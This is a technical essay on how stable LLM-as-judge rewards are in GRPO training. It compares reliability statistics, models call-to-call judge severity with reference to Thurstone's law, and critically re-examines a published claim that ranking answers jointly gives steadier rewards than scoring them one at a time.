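There are several versions of the ICC, and they treat a strict or lenient run differently. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives two formulas for comparing different judges, which also work for k runs of one judge on n answers:

consistency ICC = (MSR − MSE) ÷ (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

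absolute-agreement ICC = (MSR − MSE) ÷ (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) ÷ n)

MSR is k times the variance of the answers' means, MSC is n times the variance of the runs' means, and MSE is the variance left after removing the differences between answers and between runs.

Suppose the first run gives four answers 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the second gives each of them 0.2 more. The repeat variance is 0.02 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.81, so both show some instability. The consistency ICC is 1 because the gaps between the answers are the same in both runs. The two runs also produce identical advantages, so the consistency ICC is more relevant for training.

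**Krippendorff's alpha** compares the disagreement between repeated judgments with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the judgments among the answers:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

With Krippendorff's alpha, the user chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier treated any two different labels as equally far apart for yes-or-no judgments, but used a distance that grows with the gap for ratings from 1 to 5. If the distance is the squared difference, the observed disagreement is twice the repeat variance and the expected disagreement is about twice the total variance, so alpha is nearly equal to the ICC. Unlike the ICC, alpha also works for labels such as "A", "B" and "tie".

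High raw agreement can be no better than chance when a judge strongly favors one label. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's example, a judge gives one label 95% of the time and the other 5%. Two independent sets of such labels would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Alpha, which corrects for chance, would be about −0.05.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* defines the **flip rate** as the share of runs that don't give the most common verdict. If 43 of 50 runs prefer answer A, the flip rate is 14%. The chance that two runs disagree is higher, at 24% if the other seven runs all preferred B. The paper's average flip rate of 13.6% also includes order effects, because the order of the two answers was random in each run. Unlike repeat variance, a flip rate shows whether the noise is big enough to change which answer wins. But a flip between two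 nearly equal answers counts as much as one between a good answer and a terrible one.

**Rank correlation** measures how closely two runs agree on the order of a whole group of answers. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of answers that both runs put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two runs on eight answers disagree on 4 of the 28 pairs, tau is (24 − 4) ÷ 28, or 0.71. Two random orders have an average tau of 0. Tau can take only a few values in small groups, and with two answers it can only be 1 or −1, unless there is a tie.

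| Statistic | Judge that always gives the same score | Judge that scores at random | Comparable across scales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat variance | 0 (looks perfect) | Depends on the range of scores | No |
| ICC | Undefined | About 0 | Yes, for the same answers |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Undefined | About 0 | Yes, for the same answers and a suitable distance |
| Flip rate for pairs | 0 (looks perfect) | Close to 50% without ties | Yes, if tie rates are similar |
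| Kendall's tau | Undefined | About 0 | Yes |

Yazdani and colleagues account for ties by measuring the share of answer pairs that the judge separates and keeps in the same order across repeated judgments. A judge that ties everything scores zero on this measure.

### Comparing two formats fairly

Comparing two formats by repeat variance alone can make the less reliable one look better. Suppose a pointwise judge has a repeat variance of 0.0036 and the answers in a group are similar, with a between-answer variance of 0.0025. The ICC is 0.0025 ÷ 0.0061, or 0.41. A joint judge ranks eight answers with a repeat variance of 0.03. The total variance of a strict ranking of eight is 0.107, which leaves 0.077 for real differences between answers. Its ICC is therefore 0.72, so the joint judge is the more reliable source of rewards even though its repeat variance is about eight times as high.

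To measure judge stability, the intraclass correlation (ICC) must be computed within each question. Pointwise scores also differ between questions, since a judge gives higher scores where the model does well. These differences don't affect GRPO, but they raise an ICC that pools all the answers. Ranking rewards have the same average for every question, so a pooled ICC would favor pointwise scoring for a reason unrelated to training.

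A pooled ICC can be much higher than the ICC within a question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports pooled ICCs of 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini, with 55.3% of the variance in scores coming from differences between questions and 44.7% from repeat noise. But the average gap between the two answers to each question was at most 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. A gap of 0.36 puts each answer 0.18 from their shared average, which is a between-answer variance of about 0.03. The repeat variance was 0.36, so the ICC within a question would be roughly 0.1. The study deliberately used closely matched answers, so this is a hard case, but rollouts from a single model are often closely matched too.

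Even a well-chosen coefficient depends as much on the answers as on the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates this with KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same KR-20. Zhu then simulated sets of answers with more or less variation in quality, keeping the error rate at 4.72%. The average KR-20 ranged from 0.01 for the most uniform set to 0.68 for the most varied.

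KR-20 doesn't involve repeated calls, but the same cause affects the ICC and alpha. When the answers are more alike, there is less real variation relative to the noise, so the coefficient falls even if the judge hasn't changed. This makes fixed thresholds hard to defend. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and a lower one as a sign that the model may be unfit to judge. They measured reliability across small changes to the prompt, such as typos and synonyms. When seven judges rated dialogues, their reliabilities were all between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a response was understandable, while 27 of the 28 values for the other four criteria were 0.70 or higher. When every judge fails on the same criterion, the problem is more likely to be the criterion or the set of dialogues than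 the judges. Zhu recommends always reporting the spread of the answers next to the coefficient.

A tester can compare joint ranking with pointwise scoring by running both on the same groups of answers. The tester can also convert each run's rewards into advantages before measuring stability. Advantages have a variance of 1 in every group that isn't completely tied, so their repeat variance equals the share of noise, whatever scale the judge used. Similarly, Yazdani and colleagues compare the advantages from partial and full judging, instead of the raw rewards, when they test how many criteria a judge can skip.

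### Steady judges that are wrong

None of these statistics measures whether the judge is right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open-weight judges score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the results with ratings from nine people. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with human ratings | Average error, in points |
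|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 |

LLaMA-3-8B was more repeatable than Qwen2.5-7B but less accurate. It scored answers 23 points too high on average, and its mathematics scores barely correlated with the human scores (0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B). The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, so disagreement among the raters can't explain this. The difference in average error is clear, but the confidence intervals for the two overall correlations overlap heavily. Two judges are also far too few to show that more repeatable judges tend to be less accurate, though they do show that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still judge poorly.

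*Reliability without Validity* found the same on a much larger scale, using 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature 0. For 16 of the judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes repeated each comparison three to five times and measured test-retest reliability, the judge's agreement with itself. They also showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders. A judge without position bias should pick the first answer half the time, and they reported how far each judge's rate was from half.

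Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, but also the worst position bias, at 0.192, which means it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of only 0.002. Qwen 3 8B also did badly on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct verdicts. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.289, the third lowest of the 21. Kappa measures agreement with the correct verdicts, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

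Harder questions made the judges somewhat less stable, with average test-retest reliability falling from 0.943 on MT-Bench to 0.911 on JudgeBench. Accuracy changed far more between benchmarks. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

The paper's other main result is that raw agreement with people overstates a judge's ability. On MT-Bench, agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, so a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation, can account for only part of this gap, because correcting for it would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.78 with three equally common verdicts, or 0.70 with two. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties.

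An easy but partial way to check whether a stable judge is also accurate is to compare its scores with a second judge's. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ICC of 0.977 over three runs, but the alpha between its scores and another judge's was only 0.627. At least one of the two judges was therefore making errors that repeated calls would not reveal.

Tests of joint ranking can miss position bias. If the tester shows the answers in the same order every time, a judge that always favors the first answer will look perfectly stable. Shuffling the answers before each repeat makes this bias show up as variance in the rankings. Pointwise scoring doesn't need this step, since each call contains only one answer.

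## Why might ranking answers together be steadier?

Jia and colleagues expected joint ranking to be steadier because a single call applies one standard to every answer, while separate calls may each apply a slightly different one. For example, the pointwise prompt they used sets 0.8 for mostly solid reasoning with minor slips and 0.5 for reasoning with noticeable gaps. An answer that skips a step of algebra could fit either description. If eight answers all skip that step, eight separate calls may give some of them 0.8 and others 0.5. A judge that reads all eight in one call is more likely to treat them alike.

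### A model of call severity

Let qᵢ be the quality of answer i, meaning the score it would average over many calls. In pointwise scoring, each score is then a sum of three terms:

score of answer i = qᵢ + sᵢ + eᵢ

The term sᵢ is the severity of the call that judged answer i. It is negative in a strict call and positive in a lenient one, and it would have shifted any other answer in that call by the same amount. The residual error eᵢ covers everything else, such as missing a sign error in this particular answer. Call the variances of these two terms Vc and Ve, and assume that all the terms are independent. The difference between two answers is:

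score₁ − score₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (s₁ − s₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Independent variances add up even when the terms are subtracted, so the noise in this difference has a variance of 2(Vc + Ve).

When one call judges both answers, they share a single severity s, which cancels:

score₁ − score₂ = (q₁ + s + e₁′) − (q₂ + s + e₂′) = (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁′ − e₂′)

The noise variance is now 2Ve′, with a prime because the residual errors may be larger or smaller when the judge reads the answers together.

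If each term has a standard deviation of 0.1, each variance is 0.01. The noise variance of the difference is then 2 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.04 for separate calls and 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 for a joint call. Suppose one answer is truly better by 0.1 and the noise follows a bell curve. The worse answer then ranks first 31% of the time with separate calls and 24% of the time with a joint call. Halving the noise variance therefore prevents less than a quarter of the ranking errors.

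Joint judging is steadier only under this condition:

Ve′ < Vc + Ve

In the example, the residual variance could double before joint judging lost its advantage. But if a judge's severity hardly varies between calls, Vc is close to zero, and even a small rise in residual error makes joint judging worse than pointwise scoring.

Pointwise data can't show which case applies. Each call contains one answer, so its score combines severity and residual error, and repeated calls estimate only the sum Vc + Ve. A tester can separate the two by repeating a joint call many times. The covariance between two answers' scores then estimates the variance of their shared severity, provided that their residual errors are independent. The tester also has to look at the gaps between answers' scores. In the example, each answer's score has a repeat variance of 0.02 in both formats, and only the gaps are steadier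 in joint scoring.

Existing measurements of severity mostly compare different judges. On one collection of student essays, Sunkavalli found that the average severity of the judge models spanned 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by at most 1%. A dozen judges will usually span a wider range than two raters, but the gap is still very large. We can't infer much about Vc from these differences between judges, though, because a training run can use one judge throughout, and a very strict model could be equally strict on every call.

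Another assumption in the model is that severity shifts every answer's score by the same amount. On some of the essay tests, Sunkavalli found that a judge's offset changed with the quality of the essay, so subtracting one constant wouldn't correct it. Something similar could happen within a joint call. If the judge is strict about skipped steps, for example, only the answers that skip steps lose points, so that part of the severity doesn't cancel and belongs in Ve′.

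### Scatter rather than drift

The judge's strictness varies around an average from call to call, and would do so even if all eight calls ran at the same moment. Separate calls share no context, so one call does not affect the next. "Drift" would be a misleading name for this variation because it suggests a judge becoming steadily stricter or more lenient over time.

Under GRPO, a slow trend in severity would do no harm because it would shift all the rewards in a group equally. But when each answer is scored in its own call, scatter in severity between calls changes the answers' relative rewards. Suppose four equally good answers deserve 0.7, and the severities of their calls are +0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. The scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, which become advantages of +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. Training then reinforces one answer and discourages another, even though they are equally good. A joint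 call with a severity of −0.1 and no other error would give all four answers 0.6, so every advantage would be zero.

Subtracting the mean of a group of G answers leaves the severity sᵢ minus the group's average severity, which has a variance of Vc × (1 − 1/G). With eight answers, seven-eighths of the severity variance remains.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The idea that shared errors cancel in a comparison is almost a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always reach the same verdict. He supposed that each specimen, say a sample of handwriting, makes a slightly different impression each time, and that the better impression wins. His law is:

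S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale of quality, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions of them. r is the correlation between the two impressions' deviations within one judgment. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. x₁₂ is the share of judgments that specimen 1 wins, converted into a number of standard deviations, so winning 69% of judgments corresponds to about 0.5.

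Thurstone gave the example of a person in a generous mood, who sees both specimens as a little better than usual. This makes the correlation r positive and reduces the variance of the difference, as call severity does when both answers are scored in the same call. In the earlier example, each joint score has a noise variance of 0.02, half of which is shared, so r is 0.5. The variance of the difference is 0.02 + 0.02 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02. With separate calls, r is 0 and the variance of the difference is 0.04.

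But Thurstone also noted that if one specimen happens to look unusually fine, the other may look worse beside it, which makes r negative. With the same variances and r = −0.5, the difference has a variance of 0.06, 50% more than with separate calls. Thurstone thought this contrast was slight for complex specimens such as handwriting, and he simplified his law by setting r to zero. This may not hold for a language model reading eight derivations. Putting the answers in one call lets their errors become correlated, but the correlation isn't necessarily positive.

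British exam boards later relied on this cancellation to compare their grading standards. Under an older method, examiners decided whether another board's scripts were above, at or below a grade boundary. A lenient examiner might place two scripts above the boundary and a strict one might place both below it, even if they agreed about which was better. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, gives Andrich's 1978 proof that an examiner's severity cancels out when the examiner compares two scripts directly. The algebra is the same as for the joint call above. Bramley points out that the design of the comparison makes a statistical correction for severity unnecessary.

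An examiner marks many scripts, so a statistician can estimate that person's severity and subtract it. In pointwise scoring, severity can vary from one judge call to the next, and each call scores only one answer, so there are no other scores from which to estimate that call's severity.

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays two at a time. They assume that individual biases cancel out, which depends on the judges sharing the same criteria for quality, and that one judgment doesn't influence another. Joint ranking breaks the second assumption. A ranking of eight answers implies an order for 28 pairs, but all 28 come from one call, so they provide much less independent evidence than 28 separate comparisons would.

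### What a shared prompt does to the residual error

Reading answers side by side can make errors easier to notice. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, argue that a plausible but wrong translation stands out next to a good one. On a test with idioms and slang, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the expert human translation 51% of the time when it scored the two candidates separately and 89% of the time when it saw them together. Separate scores often tied at the top of the scale, and the test counted ties as mistakes, so better error detection may explain only part of the increase.

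Better detection doesn't always lower repeat variance. In the earlier example, the judge noticed a sign error in 80% of calls and deducted 0.5 points each time, which contributed 0.04 to the variance. Raising the detection rate to 95% cuts that to 0.012. But if the judge noticed the error in only 5% of separate calls and 50% of joint ones, the rewards would become more accurate, but the contribution would rise from 0.012 to 0.063, making them less repeatable.

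A longer prompt also gives the judge more items to mix up. When Zhang and colleagues had judges check several criteria in one call instead of one per call, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. With a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, the verdicts also matched the critiques much less often. The effects on GPT-OSS-20B, the judge in Jia and colleagues' experiment, were smaller and more mixed. Each call covered several criteria for one answer rather than several answers, but joint ranking similarly requires the judge to keep track of which remark belongs to which item.

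The other items in a prompt can also influence a verdict directly. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models grade 2,000 items per task in prompts of 25. Assigning the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about harmful comments and short student answers, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes did, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction. The models always chose the most likely token, so random token sampling can't explain the changed decisions. For four larger models, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

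The items in that experiment were unrelated, so any influence between them was a fault. In joint ranking, the judge is supposed to compare the answers. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that Ve′ equals Ve, because the other answers in the call are a source of error that pointwise scoring doesn't have.

### Separating the shared call from the ranking

Moving from pointwise scoring to joint ranking makes two changes at once. The judge sees all the answers in one context, and ranks replace scores. These changes can be made separately, which gives four combinations:

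| | Scores become rewards | Ranks become rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One call per answer | Separate scores | Separate scores, then sorted |
| One call for all answers | Joint scores | Joint ranks |

Under the severity model, the benefit comes only from judging the answers in the same call. Sorting scores from separate calls leaves the noise in each difference at 2(Vc + Ve) and does not correct any pair that severity has put in the wrong order. Scoring answers jointly helps even without ranking them, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which includes the shared severity.

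Converting scores to ranks changes how much an error matters. Suppose four answers get separate scores of 0.90, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.20. If the third score rises by 0.02, the middle two answers swap places, and each one's reward changes by a third of a point under Jia and colleagues' rule. If the top score rises by 0.10, the ranking rewards don't change. Sorting therefore magnifies small errors between close answers and removes larger errors that leave the order unchanged. Whether the rewards become steadier overall depends on how the scores are spread.

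Comparing separate scores with the same scores sorted into ranks would isolate the effect of ranks, and it takes no extra judge calls. Comparing separate scores with joint scores would isolate the effect of the shared context. Comparing sorted joint scores with joint ranks would show whether it matters that the judge writes an order instead of numbers. All three comparisons should use advantages, not raw variances.

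Jia and colleagues measured lower variance when a judge ranked answers together than when it scored them separately. These methods differ both in whether the judge sees the answers together and in whether it gives ranks or scores. The ranking prompt also included the reference answer, while the scoring prompt did not. Any of these differences could explain the lower variance.

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the four combinations by training a small model to write and grading its work out of 100. With separate scores from each of two scalar reward models, the trained model reached 72.9 and 73.1. Sorting those scores into ranks before training raised the results to 73.6 and 74.7. With a reward model that ranked the answers jointly, the trained model reached 81.3. The joint ranker was a different model with different training data, so the comparison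 can't isolate the effect of shared context or of ranks, though the larger gain seems to suggest that shared context matters far more.

The experiment shows that ranks can help even when repeat variance is close to zero, as it is in scalar reward models. Niu and colleagues attribute the gain to ranks reducing the effect of outliers. Scalar scores have no upper or lower limit, so one extreme score can distort the mean and standard deviation of its whole group. Ranks between 0 and 1 limit this distortion because their variance never exceeds 0.25. The scores of a generative judge that has to answer between 0 and 1 already have that limit.

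Yang and colleagues come closest to testing joint scores, and they used the same judges in both formats. In the joint format, they asked the judges to compare the candidate translations, rank them, and then give scores that followed the ranking, so the output mixes rankings and scores. They measured how accurately the judges ordered the translations, not how repeatable the rewards were.

Separate calls can also be given a common standard. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each question in separate calls and checked whether the best one got the highest score. They then added the same example, an answer to another question with its score, to all four prompts. The most helpful kind of example raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. Averaging eight calls per answer raised it to 81.5%, and adding the example as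 well made almost no difference. A shared standard should have helped more if differences in severity between calls had caused most of the noise. But one example may not set the standard very well, so this is only weak evidence that severity played a small part.

### When a shared call goes wrong

The drawback of joint ranking is that one bad call can corrupt the rewards of the whole group. Suppose 5% of calls go badly wrong in either format. In groups of eight, both formats spoil an average of 0.4 rewards per group. With separate calls, 34% of groups contain at least one spoiled reward, but usually only one or two. With joint calls, only 5% of groups are affected, but all eight rewards in those groups are spoiled.

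When answers are scored separately, one failed call also distorts the advantages of the other answers. If seven good answers score close to 0.75 and a failed call gives the eighth a 0, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others each get about +0.4. The false score accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the real differences among the other seven almost vanish. Joint failures are rarer in this example, but each one makes every score in the group unreliable. Longer prompts and outputs may also make a joint call more likely to fail.

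A mistake that affects only some of the answers is more damaging than a change in overall severity, because it doesn't cancel when the answers are compared. Suppose the judge wrongly decides in 10% of calls that a theorem doesn't apply to the problem, and that answers A and B use the theorem while C and D don't. The judge marks down both A and B in 10% of groups with a joint call, but in only 1% with separate calls. The joint call makes the gap between A and B steadier, but the gap between A and C stays just as noisy. When the judge makes this mistake in a joint call, training discourages every answer that used the theorem, which pushes the model away from a valid method.

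Errors can also spread between verdicts, because a joint judge produces them one after another and each becomes part of the input for the next. Xie and Alanwar tested this by editing the text partway through a call. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of later decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes an extreme case. The method looks for the first wrong step in each of several solutions, using the probabilities a language model assigns to different sets of labels. When the model judged the solutions jointly, a set of labels could score very high just because it put the first error at the same step in every solution, regardless of where the errors were. A joint ranker with a similar tendency to repeat itself could rank all the answers in a group as tied on every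 call. The ranking would then have zero variance across repeated calls but provide no training signal.

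## What did the direct comparison find?

Jia and colleagues ran one judge repeatedly on the same answers in both formats and found that joint ranking gave steadier rewards. The average repeat variance was 0.026 for pointwise scoring and 0.016 for joint ranking, which they report as a 37.6% reduction. This appears to be the only published test that directly compares the repeat variance of the two formats, so the conclusion depends heavily on how they ran it.

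### The test and its two prompts

Jia and colleagues drew 500 questions at random and generated eight answers to each, as they did in training. They kept these 4,000 answers fixed and assigned the rewards four times with each method, at temperature 0.7. That takes 16,000 judge calls for pointwise scoring and at most 2,000 for joint ranking. They then computed the repeat variance.

In training, both formats used the same judge, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Jia and colleagues don't name the judge for the stability test, but they built the rewards "exactly as in training", so they presumably used the same one. Many of the training questions come with an image, but this judge accepts only text, so neither format gave it the images.

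With the pointwise prompt, the judge sees the problem and one answer, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Between the two ends of the scale described earlier, 0.8 means minor slips, 0.5 means noticeable gaps and 0.2 means major errors, though the judge can also choose scores between these points. The prompt includes a warning that the judge can't see the image, and that a detail which could plausibly come from the image doesn't count as an error.

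The joint prompt contains the problem, the reference answer and all the answers that the verifier passed. The judge must check the reasoning steps as well as the final answers, and penalize miscalculations, invalid assumptions and logical gaps. It must give the same rank to answers that are equally correct and use similar reasoning, and must not force an order without a clear difference in quality. The judge returns a rank and a short justification for every answer, and the program converts the ranks into rewards with the win-counting rule described earlier, which counts a tie as half a win.

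### How large is the difference?

The rounded variances give a reduction of 38.5%, so the reported 37.6% was presumably calculated from less rounded figures. The reduction is smaller in standard deviations, about 22%, from 0.161 for pointwise scoring to 0.126 for joint ranking. Two pointwise scores for the same answer typically differ by about 0.23, and two ranking rewards by about 0.18.

The pointwise variance was 0.026. If a judge scores the same answer 0.5 ("noticeable gaps") half the time and 0.8 ("minor slips") the other half, the variance is 0.0225. The average answer's scores were slightly less stable than that.

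The figure for joint ranking is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how many answers the judge ranked. The table assumes rankings without ties.

| Answers ranked | Variance if the order is random | 0.016 as a share of that | What a variance of about 0.016 could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 6% | The two answers swap places in fewer than 2% of calls |
| 4 | 0.139 | 12% | The order of one neighboring pair is a coin flip and everything else is fixed |
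| 8 | 0.107 | 15% | More disorder than if all four neighboring pairs (1st and 2nd, 3rd and 4th, and so on) were coin flips |

In a group of eight, swapping two neighbors changes each one's reward by only 1/7. If the judge ordered each of the four neighboring pairs at random, the repeat variance would be 0.005. The same variance of 0.016 could therefore come from a judge that ranks two answers and almost never changes their order, or from one that ranks eight and regularly reshuffles them. Jia and colleagues don't report how many answers the judge typically ranked.

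The variance for pointwise scoring, 0.026, is 31% of the 0.083 that a judge would get by picking scores uniformly at random. Joint ranking seems to do much better by this standard, with a share of at most 15%, though a pointwise judge can also get a low share just by using a narrow part of the scale. Working out how much of each format's variance is noise also requires the between-answer variance, which Jia and colleagues don't report.

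### Rewards that could never change

In joint ranking, the judge receives only correct answers. A wrong answer gets a ranking reward of zero on every repeat, so its variance across repeats is zero. A correct answer with no correct rival also has zero variance, because Jia and colleagues set the ranking reward to zero when fewer than two answers pass the verifier. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores every answer again on each repeat, whether it is right or wrong.

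Jia and colleagues averaged the variances "over the full sampled set". The most natural reading is that the average covers all 4,000 answers, including those with a fixed reward of zero, but they don't say so. If it does, then:

average variance = share of answers ranked × average variance of the ranked answers

The average is 0.016, so dividing it by the share of answers ranked gives the variance of the rewards that the judge actually decided.

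| Share of answers ranked | Variance among ranked answers | Compared with 0.026 for pointwise scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.016 | Lower |
| 80% | 0.020 | Lower |
| 62% | 0.026 | Equal |
| 50% | 0.032 | Higher |
| 40% | 0.040 | Higher |

If the judge ranked about 62% of the answers (0.016 ÷ 0.026), the rewards it decided were as steady as the pointwise scores. If it ranked fewer, they were less steady, and the reported advantage of joint ranking came from the answers it never judged.

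Nobody outside the project can check this without knowing what share of the answers the judge ranked. That share can't exceed the share that passed the verifier. On the five benchmarks, the model answered 49.0% of questions correctly before training and 55.9% after training with joint ranking. If the 500 questions were as hard as the benchmarks, the judge ranked at most 56% of the answers, and the variance among those was at least 0.029. But the questions probably came from the training set, where the pass rate may have been quite different.

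The training set was ViRL, a collection of 38,870 questions that Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) compiled in *VL-Rethinker*. To train a model with 7 billion parameters, they selected about 16,000 questions that, by their description, the untrained model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. Taken literally, this means the untrained model failed all eight attempts on the other 59%. At most 41% of the answers could then be ranked at the start of training, which would put their variance at 0.039 or higher.

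That reading is probably too pessimistic. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same questions and a model of the same size in *AutoRubric*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team. They collected the model's correct answers to each question and had a language model list the reasoning steps those answers shared. This produced a list for 26,144 questions, or 67%, so the model must have answered many more than 41% of the questions correctly at least once. Wang and colleagues may also have dropped questions the model always got right, since these provide no wrong answers for a verifier to distinguish from right ones.

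Even with the 67% figure, the stability result is open to doubt. If the remaining third of the questions had no correct answers, the model would have to get more than 90% of its answers to the other questions right for the judge to rank 62% of all answers. This seems high for a model that gets about half of the benchmark questions right. However, accuracy on the training questions rises during training, and some questions without a list may have had one or two correct answers.

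If the average includes the fixed zeros, the judge may well have been less steady when it ranked answers than when it scored them, but this has not been shown. If the average covers only ranked answers, the 0.016 needs no adjustment.

In either case, 0.026 isn't quite the right figure for comparison, because it seems to include the scores of wrong answers. Suppose the judge ranked half of the answers, with a variance of 0.032 among them. If the pointwise variance were 0.018 for those same answers and 0.034 for the rest, the average would be 0.026, and joint ranking would be much less steady than pointwise scoring. If the two pointwise values were swapped, joint ranking would be slightly steadier. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing both methods on the same answers.

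The fixed zeros help in training because the judge can't accidentally reward a wrong answer, but this benefit comes from the verifier. A pointwise system could have it too by scoring only the answers that pass. If half of the answers passed and the scores of right and wrong answers were equally noisy, the average pointwise variance would fall from 0.026 to 0.013, which is below the variance for joint ranking.

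Ties can have a similar effect. The joint prompt encourages the judge to tie similar answers, and when it ties a whole group, every ranking reward in that group is zero. If it did this on all four repeats for half of the ranked groups, and all groups were the same size, the variance in the other half would be double the average. A tie may well be right, and a steady tie is better than a random order. But without the tie rate, readers can't tell how much of the stability comes from ties rather than consistent rankings.

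### What else differed between the two formats?

Only the joint prompt includes the reference answer. All the ranked answers have already passed the verifier, so the judge doesn't need the reference to find out which final answers are right, but it could still make the judge more consistent. A pointwise judge has to decide for itself whether the final answer is correct, often for a problem whose image it can't see. It might work out a different answer on one call and mark the response down, then accept the same response on the next. The reference removes most of that uncertainty, and a tester could add it to the pointwise prompt just as easily.

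Other differences might favor pointwise scoring. The joint prompt, as printed in the paper, has no warning that the image is missing, so the judge might sometimes treat a fact taken from the image as an unsupported claim. The prompt also calls every question a "geometry problem", which is wrong for many of them, since ViRL covers eight broad categories and Wang and colleagues include science questions and questions without images. It's hard to say how much this wording matters.

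The comparison also uses a simple form of pointwise scoring, with one overall score per answer. Half a year earlier, *AutoRubric* had criticized such scores as prone to bias and too coarse, and replaced them with a list of checkpoints for each question, about 3.5 on average. The judge decided whether the answer met each checkpoint, and the reward was the share it met. This method might be steadier than an overall score because each decision is narrower, or less steady because one changed decision moves the reward by almost 0.3. The stability test didn't include checkpoint scoring, so its result applies only to overall scores, not to pointwise scoring in general.

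Jia and colleagues don't mention shuffling the answers between repeats, so position bias may have made the rankings look more stable than they were.

They give no confidence interval either, though chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. One joint call decides the rewards of a whole group, so the sample size is 500 groups, not 4,000 answers. If the standard deviation of the variance across groups were twice its mean, the standard error would be about 0.0014 for joint ranking, 0.0023 for pointwise scoring, and 0.0027 for the difference between them. The measured difference of 0.010 is more than three times that.

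It is less clear whether the result would hold for other judges and settings. The test used one judge at one temperature, and repeatability differed widely between judges in Ayyagari's measurements. The results may also differ between stages of training, since the number of correct answers per group changes as the model improves.

### Does the rule for turning ranks into rewards matter?

Jia and colleagues also trained models with four rules for converting a ranking into rewards. The default was the win-counting rule, and the alternatives were:

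- **Tiered-rank score**, which gives evenly spaced rewards to the ranks the judge used. If A comes first and B, C and D tie for second, B, C and D each get 0. Under the default rule they would each get 1/3, because each ties with two others.
- **Inverse-rank normalization**, which gives each answer 1 divided by its rank and then stretches the results to run from 0 to 1.
- **Exponential-decay normalization**, which starts from scores that shrink exponentially with rank.

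Jia and colleagues compared the trained models by reliability-conditioned accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly with reasoning that supports the answer. Accuracy ranged from 53.24% to 54.72% across the four conversion rules, and the default rule scored highest. All four beat pointwise scoring, which reached 52.3%. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from comparing the answers and that the choice of conversion rule matters much less. The results fit that conclusion, but the 1.48-point gap between the highest and lowest rules is too small to say with confidence which rule is best without knowing how much results vary between training runs.

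The experiment shows very little about judge stability, because Jia and colleagues measured the accuracy of the trained models and reported a repeat variance only for the default rule. But the choice of rule can change the repeat variance a lot, even if the judge's rankings stay the same. For four answers ranked without ties, the default rule gives scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, while the inverse-rank rule gives 1, 0.33, 0.11 and 0. The table shows the average repeat variance when two of the answers swap places half the time and the other two never move.

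| Unstable pair | Default rule | Inverse-rank rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.0139 | 0.0556 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.0139 | 0.0062 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.0139 | 0.0015 |

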